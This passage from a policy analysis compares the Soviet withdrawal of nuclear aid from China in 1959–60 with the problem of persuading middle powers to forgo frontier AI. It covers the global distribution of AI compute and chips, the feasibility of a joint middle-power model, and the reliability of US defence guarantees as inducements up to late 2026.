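On 20 June 1959 the Soviet leadership explained in its *Letter from the Communist Party of the Soviet Union Central Committee* (1959) why it was withholding a sample atomic bomb and its design from China. Moscow was negotiating a nuclear test ban with the United States and Britain in Geneva, and the letter argued that the talks might collapse if the West learned that China was getting a sample bomb. It added that China did not yet need the design because it would take at least two more years to produce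 the material for a weapon. Soviet experts would meanwhile keep helping China build a nuclear industry. The letter also promised that Soviet nuclear weapons would protect every socialist country in a war.

In July the Chinese leaders decided to build the bomb by themselves and allowed eight years for it. They later gave the project the code name 596, for the year and month of the Soviet letter.

Soviet nuclear experts began leaving China in June 1960. On 18 July the Soviet Embassy in Beijing (1960) notified China that Moscow was recalling all its military and civilian experts. Taiwan Today quotes the *People's Daily* as dating the notice to 16 July. Every Soviet specialist in the nuclear industry had left by 23 August. They took important blueprints with them, though some left documents for their Chinese colleagues.

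The Chinese party complained in a letter of February 1964 that Moscow had withdrawn 1,390 experts, torn up 343 contracts and scrapped 257 joint projects within a month (*Seven Letters Exchanged Between the Central Committees*, Foreign Languages Press, 1964). Khrushchev had told the East German leadership in 1960 that about 1,500 specialists were in China (*Letter, Khrushchev to the Central Committee of The Socialist Unity Party*). These totals for experts in all fields are fairly close, but figures for those in the nuclear programme differ more than fourfold.

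| Experts counted | Number | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| All fields, 1958 | 2,419 | Pantsov and Pivovarov |
| All fields, July 1960 | About 1,500 | Khrushchev |
| All fields, withdrawn in 1960 | 1,390 | Chinese party letter, Foreign Languages Press |
| Nuclear programme | More than 1,000 | A former Chinese vice-minister, in Shen and Xia |
| Nuclear programme | 640 | Russian sources, in Shen and Xia |
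| Initial design and construction of nuclear plants, 1955–59 | 233 | Chinese historians, in Shen and Xia |

The lowest figure covers a narrower group, which explains part of the gap.

Moscow had promised to help with 30 nuclear projects. By September 1960 only nine were complete, and another nine shut down for lack of Soviet equipment and materials. China nevertheless exploded a device of about 25 kilotons on 16 October 1964, according to *Chinese Becomes A Nuclear Nation*. The test came a little over five years after the Soviet letter, well within the eight years Chinese leaders had allowed.

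### Why Moscow stopped

The test-ban talks, the reason given in the June 1959 letter, were probably a genuine but incomplete explanation. Soviet leaders feared that a Chinese test would give the West grounds to abandon a ban, and disarmament diplomacy had already made them cautious about missile aid in 1956. But Moscow had proposed a test ban at the United Nations in January 1957, nine months before it promised China the bomb model, and the stalling began well before the letter.

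Fear of being dragged into a war fits the timing better. In April 1958 Khrushchev assured Premier Zhou Enlai that the model would come quickly. After the shelling of Jinmen he wanted to reconsider, and decided that unless relations improved, China should master the technology "the later the better". Roland Timerbaev, a Russian historian of the programme, also attributes the decision to this fear. China's actions seem to have mattered more than Mao's words, because the aid continued after Mao shocked Khrushchev in November 1957 by remarking that if half of mankind died in a nuclear war, the survivors would live under socialism.

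Shen and Xia put more weight on Khrushchev's position at home. He expanded the aid in 1954 and 1957, when he needed Mao's political support, and cut it once he was secure. This would explain why an earlier crisis over Taiwan, in 1954 and 1955, did not stop the aid, but China had coordinated with Moscow during that crisis, which could also explain it. Shen and Xia infer his motive mostly from the sequence of events.

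Ideology explains the 1960 recall of Soviet experts better than it explains Moscow's refusal to provide a bomb. In its note, the Soviet Embassy in Beijing, which had an obvious interest in blaming China, complained that Chinese officials were pressing political tracts on the experts to turn them against their own party, ignoring their advice and even burning their recommendations. The Chinese party accused Moscow of using the experts to exert political pressure. Whichever side was more at fault, the test-ban talks could hardly have required Moscow to recall experts in every field.

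According to the note, Moscow had offered in 1956–57 and again in 1958 to withdraw its experts, and China had asked them to stay both times. China disliked depending on them but still wanted their help.

### What Moscow could not take back

A state that receives aid keeps the knowledge and finished plants it has gained, even if the aid stops. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Physics had about 60 nuclear physicists when a leading Soviet physicist arrived in May 1957 and, according to the institute's former head, 6,000 when he left in November 1959. Moscow stopped delivering equipment, but it could not take back what these physicists had learned.

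Accounts differ on how much Soviet aid sped up China's bomb. Shen and Xia think that China could not have tested one in 1964 without the Soviet agreements. TDHJ's *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?* rejects Soviet claims that the aid saved China at least 15 years, and argues that it hindered the program in the longer term. It cites two Chinese scholars who found that Moscow left some promises unfulfilled and was vague about others. The unfinished aid may well have caused delays, but the thousands of trained scientists and a working reactor almost certainly helped somewhat.

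Aid of this kind also makes it harder to persuade the recipient to accept restraint later. In the earlier hypothetical example, if foreign help raises the programme's chance of success from 30% to 40%, the state would accept the promise only if it were at least 80% likely to hold, up from 60%.

Moscow also lost influence through the break. A Soviet embassy secretary cited by Shen and Xia called the decision to withhold the model a blunder because it came too late to stop the programme and left Moscow without leverage. When Moscow later offered to send experts again, the Chinese party replied in its 1964 letter that the Chinese people could not trust it.

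Moscow may have had little leverage left to lose by withdrawing its aid. The Wilson Center's *Sino-Soviet Nuclear Relations* notes that China publicly supported Soviet disarmament proposals until the late 1950s. But in 1958, while still receiving the aid, China did not answer a Soviet request to support a ban on producing and testing nuclear weapons, and it shelled Jinmen without warning. In 1959, when Moscow asked for China's views on the spread of nuclear weapons, China replied that it expected Moscow to deliver the equipment it had promised.

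China already wanted to be self-reliant before the cut-off. Mao spoke in 1955 of succeeding alone, and Nie said in 1956 that missile research would go ahead with or without Soviet aid. On 11 July 1960, a week before the embassy's note, Zhou told officials to rely mainly on their own research (*Some Remarks by Zhou Enlai on a Report by Nie Rongzhen*, 1960). Some nuclear experts had already left by then, so he may have seen the recall coming. The Soviet decisions settled the matter, because after June 1959 anyone in Beijing who preferred to wait for Soviet help had a much weaker case.

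Soviet leaders offered China nuclear protection in 1950, 1954, 1958 and 1959, but despite these offers and the defence treaty, Mao wanted his own bomb throughout this period. One reason was status, which a foreign guarantee could not provide. In 1958 he complained that some people thought a country without the bomb counted for nothing. He also had reason to doubt that the protection would last. By 1969, after border clashes, he feared a Soviet nuclear strike, according to China Books Review's *The Bomb Is Back* (2026).

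### What Moscow could have done differently

Moscow helped China build the bomb and never offered it a reward for forgoing one, so this case cannot show whether a good enough offer would have worked. Moscow came closest to such an offer in its letter of June 1959, in which it asked China to wait and repeated its promise of protection. But Moscow also broke an earlier promise in that letter, and China had by then been working towards a bomb for four years. Moscow's aims had also changed from rewarding Mao to restraining him.

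China was also unusually able to continue its nuclear program without Soviet help. It had its own uranium, a huge population and several leading scientists who had trained in the West. A small state that lost its supplier of AI chips might resent the loss as much as China did and still be unable to replace the chips.

Moscow could instead have supplied a service and kept the means of production. It could have kept supplying fuel for research reactors without helping China enrich uranium, or it could have stationed nuclear weapons in China under Soviet control, as American intelligence predicted in 1958 that it might. It could then have withdrawn the fuel or the weapons without leaving China a bomb industry. The equivalent for AI is to offer access to models through an interface while withholding large computing clusters and training methods.

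Mao would probably have refused the service, or accepted it while building his own programme. He rejected shared ownership of a radio station he wanted, even though Moscow offered to pay most of the cost. A service suits a government that mainly wants a technology's benefits, but has much less to offer one that wants independence, unless it comes with some control that the supplier can't take back.

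Moscow could also have ended the aid more gradually. In his remarks of 11 July, Zhou planned to keep the experts until their contracts expired and to see most of them off warmly. Letting the contracts run out would have ended the aid without breaking Moscow's word, and might have preserved some Soviet influence in the meantime. The Chinese party argued in 1964 that any country that unilaterally cancels such a contract should pay compensation. A clause requiring this, with money deposited in advance, would have made the original promise more believable, but also more expensive for Khrushchev to break when he changed his mind after Jinmen.

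## Who has the chips, computing power and researchers

Building frontier AI without American or Chinese help would require advanced chips, data centres to run them in and researchers who know how to train large models. No third state has enough of all three today, although several have a large share of one. China, by contrast, had what it needed to finish its nuclear bomb alone.

Third states fall into four groups by their defence ties: US treaty allies, US partners without a treaty, states close to China, and states tied to neither power. China's closest partners, besides its ally North Korea, include Russia and Pakistan. India, Malaysia, Indonesia and Switzerland are tied to neither power. Brazil is a US ally under the Rio Treaty, but in practice it does not align closely with either power.

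### Computing power by location and owner

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. That leaves roughly 18% for everyone else. The American share of new computing power rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, according to the Taiwanese reporter 何 (2026) in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but many of them are weaker models.

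*AI Compute Sovereignty*, by Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, counts computing power by the country it is located in, the nationality of the companies that own the data centres, and the nationality of the firms that supplied the chips. It covers nine public cloud providers with about 70% of the global market. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that the study found 132 cloud regions (clusters of large, interconnected data centres) with AI chips, in 33 countries. The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded* gives the totals by the provider's nationality. The table shows these counts beside Epoch's estimates.

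| Measure | United States | China | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power by destination, since 2022 | 72% | About 10% | About 18% |
| Known clusters by location, May 2025 | About 75% | 15% | About 10% |
| Computing power by owner, end of 2025 | At least 71% | Just over 5% | At most 24% |
| AI cloud regions by location | 26 | 22 | 84 |
| AI cloud regions by provider's nationality | 87 | 39 | 6 |

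American companies run at least 61 AI cloud regions outside the United States, and Chinese companies run at least 17 outside China. European companies run six, although the European Union has 27 regions.

The cloud census gives a small region the same weight as a huge one. It also leaves out smaller local providers and private clusters, so it would not count SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* tracks individual sites using satellite images and permits, but its 86 sites hold only about 44% of the world's AI computing power. The Federal Reserve (2026) uses Epoch's cluster data in a note and treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds because little information about Chinese clusters is public.

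Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* excludes smuggled chips from its estimate of chip ownership. Epoch AI separately estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s (range 290,000 to 1.6 million) into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's computing power. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the world total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. On those numbers, counting the smuggled chips would raise the Chinese-owned share from just over 5% to about 9%.

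Official trade statistics point to one smuggling route. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, as Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad, which no count of chips in China would show. And in November 2026 about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports to the mainland, according to Reuters reporting relayed by Crawford (2026), in *Where Are the Chips Now?*

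### Who controls a data centre in the Gulf

Suppose an Emirati company builds a data centre near Abu Dhabi and fills it with 100,000 Nvidia chips under an American export licence. It hires an American cloud company to run the site, and the cloud company rents all the chips to a laboratory in California. Customs records would list the computing power under the United Arab Emirates, a register of owners would list it under the Emirati company, and the Oxford census would list the provider and the chip vendor as American.

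The Emirati government could stop a training run by cutting off the power or ordering an inspection, but it could not easily start one, because the laboratory has the training methods and the cloud company has the staff and software that keep the cluster working. Washington could order the cloud company to shut out a customer, and could refuse licences for the next generation of chips. If the Emirati government seized the building, it would have a large stock of ageing chips but would still need researchers. The site gives the country bargaining power, but not the ability to build frontier AI on its own.

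This arrangement is common outside the Gulf too. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) covers 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States. American companies operate 18% of the projects, which account for 48% of the total investment. Among projects with a reported AI use, the American share of investment is 56%. Projects operated by Chinese companies account for 5% of the total investment, though this is probably an underestimate because China publishes so little.

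Under international law, a government can claim authority over its own companies even when they act abroad. Richardson and colleagues caution that this claim gives the government control only if it can enforce the claim and the company cooperates. They could not identify an operator for 36% of the investment, and their data end in 2024, before the largest Gulf projects.

If a state only hosts data centres that American companies run, Washington could order those companies not to train frontier AI there, so it has less reason to offer the state something in return for signing an agreement.

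### Chips, researchers and models

American companies design most AI chips, and Nvidia's account for over 60% of the world's AI computing power. The Netherlands makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon, and TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost every leading AI chip. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung and the American company Micron are the main makers of the fast memory these chips need. China's Huawei also designs AI chips, but Epoch AI expects it to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. That could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory.

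The next table lists these roles alongside two counts from Stanford's AI Index. A dash means the state does not lead in design, lithography, fabrication or memory.

| State | Defence tie | Part in chip-making | AI authors and inventors, 2025 | Notable models, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | | Design, memory | 220,520 | 50 |
| China | | Design, fabrication | Not covered | 30 |
| South Korea | US treaty ally | Memory, fabrication | 5,960 | 5 |
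| Netherlands | US treaty ally | Lithography | 13,960 | None listed |
| Japan | US treaty ally | Other chip-making machines | 6,280 | None listed |
| Germany | US treaty ally | — | 48,520 | None listed |
| United Kingdom | US treaty ally | — | 34,370 | 1 |
| Canada | US treaty ally | — | 31,450 | 1 |
| France | US treaty ally | — | 18,820 | 1 |
| Taiwan | US partner, no treaty | Fabrication | Not listed | None listed |
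| Israel | US partner, no treaty | — | 5,190 | None listed |
| Saudi Arabia | US partner, no treaty | — | 3,430 | None listed |
| United Arab Emirates | US partner, no treaty | — | 3,090 | None listed |
| Russia | Close to China | — | Not listed | None listed |
| India | Neither | — | 50,460 | None listed |

The count of authors and inventors includes anyone with a visible record of AI research, software or models, but far fewer people could lead a frontier training run. It also leaves out China, a serious omission. Nine of the ten most common undergraduate institutions among researchers at a leading AI conference in 2025 were Chinese, according to City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*.

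Epoch's staff choose the notable models by hand, for reasons such as record performance or heavy citation, so the list does not cover every model. Ownership also complicates it, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but its models belong to an American company. South Korea is more independent, since the Korean company LG produced four of the country's five notable models.

The rest of the supply chain shows a similar gap between companies and territory. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the chain into 137 elements, such as helium, chip design and data-centre capacity. Companies headquartered in Switzerland supply nine of them, but only one is produced in Switzerland. Vietnam hosts four, but its companies supply only one. A government needs authority over a company's headquarters to stop it selling abroad, and authority over the land a factory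 stands on to inspect it.

### Could middle powers build a frontier model together?

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a memo published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, makes the strongest case that what it calls "bridge powers" could build frontier AI together. These are countries with substantial AI talent and computing power, but too little to reach the frontier alone. The cost of running a model rises with the number of users, but the cost of training it does not, so several governments could split the training cost and each use the model.

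In their memo, Abecassis and colleagues propose a joint project with a few core facilities and streamlined management, citing CERN and Airbus as precedents. They find three alternatives inadequate. A foreign company or government can cut off access to a closed model. Open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones, and their home governments may stop releasing them once they become dangerous enough. National champions would each have to pay for the same infrastructure.

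The leading AI training run is projected to cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from about $0.5 billion in 2025, and the leading cluster $20.6 billion, up from $3 billion. By comparison, EU commitments total more than €20 billion and include five "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 AI chips each by 2027.

A single gigafactory would have enough hardware to train a very large model. Google's recent chips provide about 2.5 times the computing power of an H100, judging by shipment figures in Epoch AI's *AI chips*. A gigafactory with chips this powerful could perform about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, which is twenty times Belfield's threshold for extra scrutiny.

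Keeping up would be much harder. The five sites together would hold the equivalent of 1.25 million H100s, while Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, shipped the equivalent of 2 million in the third quarter of 2026 alone. One leading cluster in 2028 is projected to cost most of what the EU has committed, and the strongest laboratories may build several clusters and train several models a year. America's biggest technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, according to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026). The *Blueprint* put their 2025 spending at just over $300 billion.

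The projections may also be too low. Their assumed growth in cluster costs is based on data that run to early 2025. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers was then doubling every nine months, but since August 2024 the record for a single site has doubled every seven months. At that pace, the largest site at the end of 2027 would be about twelve times as powerful as the largest when the *Blueprint* appeared. Abecassis and colleagues note that Anthropic's chief executive expected training runs of $5 billion to $10 billion by 2026, several times their own figure for that year.

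The *Blueprint*'s claim about talent is weaker than it sounds. It counts 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers as having ties to countries other than the United States and China, but a researcher born in Canada who works for Google in California counts towards the 87 and would have to be persuaded to move. Stanford's index offers some encouragement, since the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, though this does not mean that those already there want to leave. The *Blueprint* also says that Meta struggled to reach the frontier despite abundant chips and data, partly because it had too few leading researchers. A new intergovernmental project would probably face the same problem with less money.

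China's record supports the *Blueprint*, since its laboratories produced 30 notable models in 2025 with far less computing power than their American rivals had. But in October 2025 China's known clusters had the equivalent of 231,000 H100s, almost three times as many as the G7 countries other than the United States combined, so the middle powers would start with less computing power than China had.

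They would also depend on Washington for chips, as the memo's notes acknowledge. The United States could delay the project by refusing export licences, though the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan could retaliate by withholding chipmaking machines or memory. *Programmable Sovereignty* proposes that such countries pursue the more modest goal of pooling enough computing power to have a fallback if a supplier cuts them off, without trying to match the two leaders at every stage.

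No third state is likely to catch up with the frontier alone within a few years. South Korea has the best mix of chips and models, and France's Mistral has produced models somewhat below the frontier at lower cost. For both countries, and for India, adapting an open-weight Chinese model would cost less than training their own. Together, the middle powers could probably train a model a year or two behind the frontier.

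A limit agreed by the United States and China would change this calculation, because the frontier would stop moving. Suppose they stopped in 2028 at the level of the *Blueprint*'s $6.6 billion training run. If better algorithms kept cutting the computation needed by two-thirds each year, the same result would cost about $245 million by 2031, even if chip prices didn't fall. Many governments could afford that on their own. The middle powers therefore matter more to an agreement than their present distance from the frontier suggests.

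### The states whose abstention would matter

The number of signatures needed depends on where the limit lies. In the Oxford census, 24 countries host public cloud hardware suited to training. Many of them could reach the 10²⁴ FLOP ceiling proposed by Scher and colleagues with a small part of it. For training near the frontier, or supplying those who attempt it, twelve states stand out:

- US treaty allies: the Netherlands, South Korea, Japan, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Canada
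- US partners without a treaty: Taiwan, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia
- States allied to neither power: India and Malaysia

The Gulf states are on the list for their capital and data centres, India for its researchers, and Malaysia for its data centres and its apparent role in chip smuggling. Cheap electricity alone would not put a country on the list. *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (Lokshin, 2026) modelled the trade in AI computing across 85 countries and found that production costs differ by only 12–20%, because most of the cost is chips, which are priced much the same everywhere. Stable regulation, finance and the trust of foreign buyers matter more.

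Seven of the twelve are US treaty allies, and the other five have no defence treaty with either the United States or China. None is among China's closest partners. Of those partners, Russia would be the most likely to qualify, but it has no notable model in Stanford's count for 2025 and no leading role in chip-making.

The Netherlands and Taiwan matter mainly as suppliers. A promise not to train frontier models would achieve little if they kept selling chipmaking machines and chips to states outside the agreement, so the United States and China would also have to ask them to restrict those exports.

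## American defence commitments and the doubts about them

Seven of the twelve states that matter most to a limit on frontier AI are American treaty allies. Washington could offer those seven firmer protection, or offer one of the other five its first American defence guarantee. The value of either offer depends on what American promises oblige the United States to do and whether other governments expect Washington to keep them.

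### What the treaties require

Under Article 5 of NATO's *North Atlantic Treaty*, an armed attack on one member in Europe or North America counts as an attack on all. Each member must then assist by taking "such action as it deems necessary, including the use of armed force", so it decides for itself whether to fight. CEPA, a think tank in Washington, explains that the United States worded the article so that aggressive European actions could not draw it into a war and it would not have to defend Europe's colonies. Among islands, the treaty covers only those in the North Atlantic north of the Tropic of Cancer, so an attack on Hawaii would not trigger Article 5.

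The Pacific treaties require less. In the *Mutual Defense Treaty* (1953) between the United States and South Korea, each side recognises that an attack on the other in the Pacific area would endanger its own peace and safety, and promises to "act to meet the common danger", subject to its constitutional processes. The treaties with Japan, the Philippines and Australia use very similar language. In the Lieber Institute's *A Tale of Tenacity, Tensions, and Ambiguity*, the international lawyer Erika de Wet concludes that none of these treaties obliges one party to defend another by force, only to consult and consider a response.

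| Promise to | Attacks covered | What the United States must do |
|---|---|---|
| NATO members | In Europe, North America and the North Atlantic | Assist with the action it deems necessary |
| South Korea | In the Pacific area, on territory under either party's administration | Act to meet the common danger |
| Japan | In territory under Japan's administration | Act to meet the common danger |
| Philippines | On home territory, Pacific islands, and forces, public vessels or aircraft in the Pacific | Act to meet the common danger |
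| Australia | In the Pacific area | Act to meet the common danger |
| Qatar (executive order) | On territory, sovereignty or critical infrastructure | Take all lawful and appropriate measures |

Disputed territory adds to the uncertainty. The United States has long understood its *Treaty of Mutual Cooperation and Security* with Japan (1960) to cover the Senkaku Islands, which Japan administers and China claims. The Philippine treaty covers either side's public vessels and aircraft in the Pacific. American officials have confirmed that this includes the South China Sea but have not promised to defend any particular reef or island there.

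The NATO and South Korean treaties each allow a party to leave a year after giving notice. That would give an ally that had closed its AI laboratories little time to rebuild them. Since December 2023 an American statute has barred presidents from leaving NATO without an act of Congress or the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. No court has tested the statute, and it does not cover the Pacific treaties.

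### The promise to Qatar

On 29 September 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order promising to defend Qatar. The order, *Assuring the Security of the State of Qatar* (Federal Register, 2025), commits the United States to respond to an armed attack with "all lawful and appropriate measures", including military ones if necessary. It uses the word "guarantee", which the treaties avoid, and omits their reference to constitutional processes. It also names critical infrastructure, so it might cover an armed attack on a data centre.

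The executive order on Qatar is much weaker in law than its wording suggests. It creates no right that anyone can enforce against the United States, and the Senate never voted on it. CSIS's *Why Trump’s Executive Order on Qatar Marks a Historic Shift* notes that the next president could easily reverse it. The strongest reason to expect the promise to last is probably the large American air base in Qatar, which any president would hesitate to lose.

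Trump issued the order guaranteeing Qatar's security three weeks after Israel bombed Doha, and CSIS interprets it as part of an effort to make amends. The Quincy Institute describes the bombing as the first attack by one major non-NATO ally on another. Qatar promised nothing new in return for the order. Jonathan Ruhe of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America complained in Axios' *U.S. security guarantee for Qatar sparks jealousy and confusion* (2025) that "checkbook diplomacy" could achieve more than the burden-sharing Washington demands of its allies. For an AI bargain, the order is a precedent for granting a guarantee within weeks, but one that the giver can revoke at any time.

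Five months later, on 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel began a military campaign against Iran, and Iran retaliated by striking all six members of the Gulf Cooperation Council, including Qatar. Quilliam and Alexander (2026), in *Iran and Gaza conflicts teach Gulf states a hard-power lesson*, argue that these states should no longer rely on America for security guarantees. Officials quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) said that by August some Gulf governments had begun to debate whether hosting large American bases was still useful. One official complained that Trump had started the war and the Gulf was suffering the consequences.

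The war shows that a state can be attacked because its protector is at war. A Gulf government considering a new guarantee would have to weigh that risk even if it fully trusted the promise. The war is poor evidence that Washington would abandon Qatar, because American forces were already fighting Qatar's attacker. The Gulf states still rely on the United States as a close security partner and have no obvious replacement.

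### Why troops and planning matter

Since the treaties leave so much to Washington's judgement, allies look for other evidence that it would fight. The United States keeps about 28,500 troops in South Korea and more than 50,000 in Japan. A major attack on either country would probably kill Americans, which would make it harder for a president to stay out. Removing the troops would take time and be easy to see, so the ally would have some warning that the promise was weakening.

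Joint planning makes military help faster and more useful. Officers who have trained together know which ports, airfields and radio systems they would use. Each army can also specialise because it expects the other to fill the gaps. NATO's senior military commander has always been an American. Even the Qatar order directs the Pentagon to maintain joint contingency plans.

Under nuclear sharing, the United States stores nuclear bombs in several European countries whose pilots train to drop them. American forces keep custody of the bombs, and only the US president can authorise their use. Host countries take part in planning, and an attacker would have to take account of the American weapons on their territory.

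China could sign a defence treaty quickly, but it would need years to build forces and habits like these. It has far fewer military facilities abroad than the United States and has never stationed nuclear weapons in other countries. It has also pledged never to use nuclear weapons first. If it kept that pledge, it could not promise to answer a conventional invasion of a partner with a nuclear strike, as the United States can. To match the American offer, China would have to change its nuclear doctrine and its policy on alliances.

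### Four ways to use a guarantee

The largest new benefit would be a defence guarantee for a state that has none, but few of the important states could receive one as part of an AI agreement. China would be very unlikely to sign a limit on AI that included an American defence treaty with Taiwan. India and Malaysia avoid alliances. That leaves Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Saudi Arabia has long sought a mutual defence pact with Washington, but CSIS says the effort has stalled. In September 2025, Saudi Arabia signed one with Pakistan instead.

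A treaty with either Gulf state would need approval from two-thirds of the Senate. A president could issue an executive order alone, but a government would be unwise to give up frontier AI permanently in return for an order that might last only until the next president takes office. The United States would also take on a new risk of war. *Legacy or Liability?* (Chivvis, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), an audit of seven American alliances for the Carnegie Endowment, warns that Washington could offer allies more protection than is warranted to win them over to its strategy. An AI bargain would add to the temptation to offer too much.

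The United States could strengthen its guarantees to existing allies by sending more troops or air defences, giving an ally a larger part in nuclear planning, or saying more precisely which attacks it would respond to. Some of these benefits could be conditional. For instance, an extra air-defence unit could stay in Japan for as long as inspectors confirmed that Japan was not training frontier models. If Japan broke the limit, it would lose the unit but the 1960 treaty would remain in force, so this would be a real inducement.

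A guarantee could also cover AI-enabled attacks. A state that forgoes frontier AI may fear that someone will use a more capable model to disable its power grid or banks. The treaties refer to armed attack, and an operation that breaks software without killing anyone may not count as one. NATO members agreed in 2014 that a cyberattack could trigger Article 5, and the United States and Japan reached a similar position on their treaty in 2019. Washington could go further by promising to treat a sufficiently destructive AI-enabled attack as an armed attack, and to help the ally prevent and repair the damage.

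Such a promise would address a weakness that the AI agreement itself might create. It could be worth something even to a state with a treaty and a large American garrison, though it would not help an ally that feared the United States itself. It would also be hard to make believable, because investigators may need weeks to establish who carried out a cyberattack, and troops stationed in the country would not stand in its way. The nearest equivalent to those troops would be shared security teams working inside the ally's networks, but they would also give Washington access to systems that the ally may prefer to keep private.

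An inducement leaves a state that refuses it no worse off than before. Threatening to withdraw a defence guarantee is therefore coercion, because a treaty ally that refuses would lose protection it had already been promised. For the same reason, Washington cannot create an inducement by casting doubt on the guarantee and then offering to reaffirm it.

Planned withdrawals blur the distinction between a benefit and a threat. Suppose the Pentagon had already decided to remove a brigade from Germany, then offered to leave it there if Germany accepted the limit. The offer would be a benefit if the decision was genuine, but a threat if the Pentagon had invented the plan in order to bargain. Germany might be unable to tell which it was, and when a government often threatens to leave, even its sincere offers look like threats.

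### Reasons for doubt since 2025

Trump has tied protection to payment more openly than his predecessors did. In March 2025 he told reporters that he would not defend allies that did not spend enough, a condition that does not appear in Article 5. At The Hague that June, NATO's members promised to invest 5% of GDP in defence by 2035, with 3.5% for core spending such as troops and weapons and 1.5% for related spending such as cyber security and roads that can carry heavy military vehicles (NATO, 2026). Canada and Belgium spent about 2% in 2025 (Al-Monitor, 2026), so each would have to raise core spending as a share of GDP by about three-quarters to reach 3.5%.

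The dispute continued after the pledge. In March 2026, according to Fine Day Radio, Trump called allies "cowards" and described NATO without the United States as a paper tiger. Janes' *Ankara summit underscores NATO unity as defence spending risks persist* (2026) reports that he was still dissatisfied with their contributions and their help against Iran when the members met in Ankara in July.

Tariffs gave allies a different reason to worry. In April 2025 Trump announced rates of 20% on the European Union, 24% on Japan and 25% on South Korea, which already had a free-trade agreement with the United States. Deals that July set the general rate at 15% for all three. Chivvis and colleagues judge that the tariffs appear to have eroded trust. A trade dispute is only indirect evidence of how the United States would act in a war, but South Korea could reasonably doubt that its defence treaty is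 more reliable than its trade agreement.

The dispute over Greenland bears more directly on defence. Greenland belongs to the Kingdom of Denmark, a founding member of NATO. On 17 January 2026 Trump threatened tariffs on eight European members of NATO unless the United States could buy the island. He dropped the threat four days later, but Greenland still caused friction at the Ankara summit in July. The United States had threatened economic punishment against countries it is committed to defend, in a dispute over an ally's territory, and Article 5 does nothing to prevent such threats.

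Official strategy also points to a smaller American role. The National Security Strategy of December 2025 called for Europe to take primary responsibility for its own defence. Under the National Defense Strategy of January 2026, South Korea is expected to take primary responsibility for deterring North Korea, with more limited American support. Neither document ended a treaty or a nuclear guarantee. But if Lanoszka is right that allies judge a guarantee mainly by the conventional troops behind it, a planned reduction could weaken their confidence even if the nuclear guarantee stays the same.

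### The Shenzhen summit

On 19 November 2026 Trump met Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen, at the first summit of the three countries' leaders. Trump's stated goal was to begin talks on nuclear disarmament. New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals, had expired in February. Frank (2026) reports in *Trump Heads to Asia for Historic Meeting With Xi and Putin* that Trump had rejected a Russian proposal to extend it for a year because he wanted a new agreement that included China. The United States and Russia each have more than 5,000 warheads, while China has an estimated 600 or more and has shown little interest in joining one.

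American allies were nervous before the summit. The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, publicly asked Washington for "no surprises", according to *U.S. allies on edge as Trump heads to summit with Xi and Putin* (Ravid, 2026). Japanese officials privately raised concerns about the message the summit might send on Taiwan. Some diplomats spoke of "Yalta II", after the 1945 conference at which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union helped shape post-war Europe.

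The leaders made no such bargain. They met for less than 90 minutes and issued a declaration that endorsed reform of the United Nations, higher production of refined petroleum and immunity for state officials. They also agreed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Lotz (2026), in *Trump, Putin and Xi end historic nuclear summit with no major deal*, found no arms reductions in the declaration, no timetable for talks and no mention of Ukraine or Iran. AsiaOne's *Trump's personalised diplomacy hits its limits with 3-way summit* (2026) reports no sign of progress on Taiwan or AI either.

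European governments were still indignant that Trump had called Putin a friend and that Europe had no part in the talks. Merz called the meeting a photo opportunity. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin conclude historic summit* (2026), Jonathan Eyal of the RUSI think tank in London took the leaders' attack on international courts as a sign that big powers dictate and small ones suffer. Allies had feared a deal at their expense. They got a display of friendliness instead, which is much weaker evidence that Washington would abandon them than such a deal would have been.

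Six days later Trump met NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, in Florida. NATO's version of their joint statement urged Russia to avoid expanding the war. The version Trump (2026) posted, *A Joint Statement Made by President Donald J. Trump and Secretary General*, urged "Russia and Ukraine" to do so. King (2026) points out in *Trump Adds Two Words That Change Meaning of NATO Statement* that the change made Ukraine equally responsible for avoiding escalation. Ukraine is not a treaty ally, but European members of NATO regard its defence as part of their own.

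An agreement between Washington and Beijing to limit AI would resemble what these allies feared in Shenzhen, because two leaders would settle a question that affected everyone and then ask the others to accept the answer. Consulting allies before the two powers fixed the terms might win more cooperation than offering them an extra benefit afterwards.

### Allied opinion and nuclear debates

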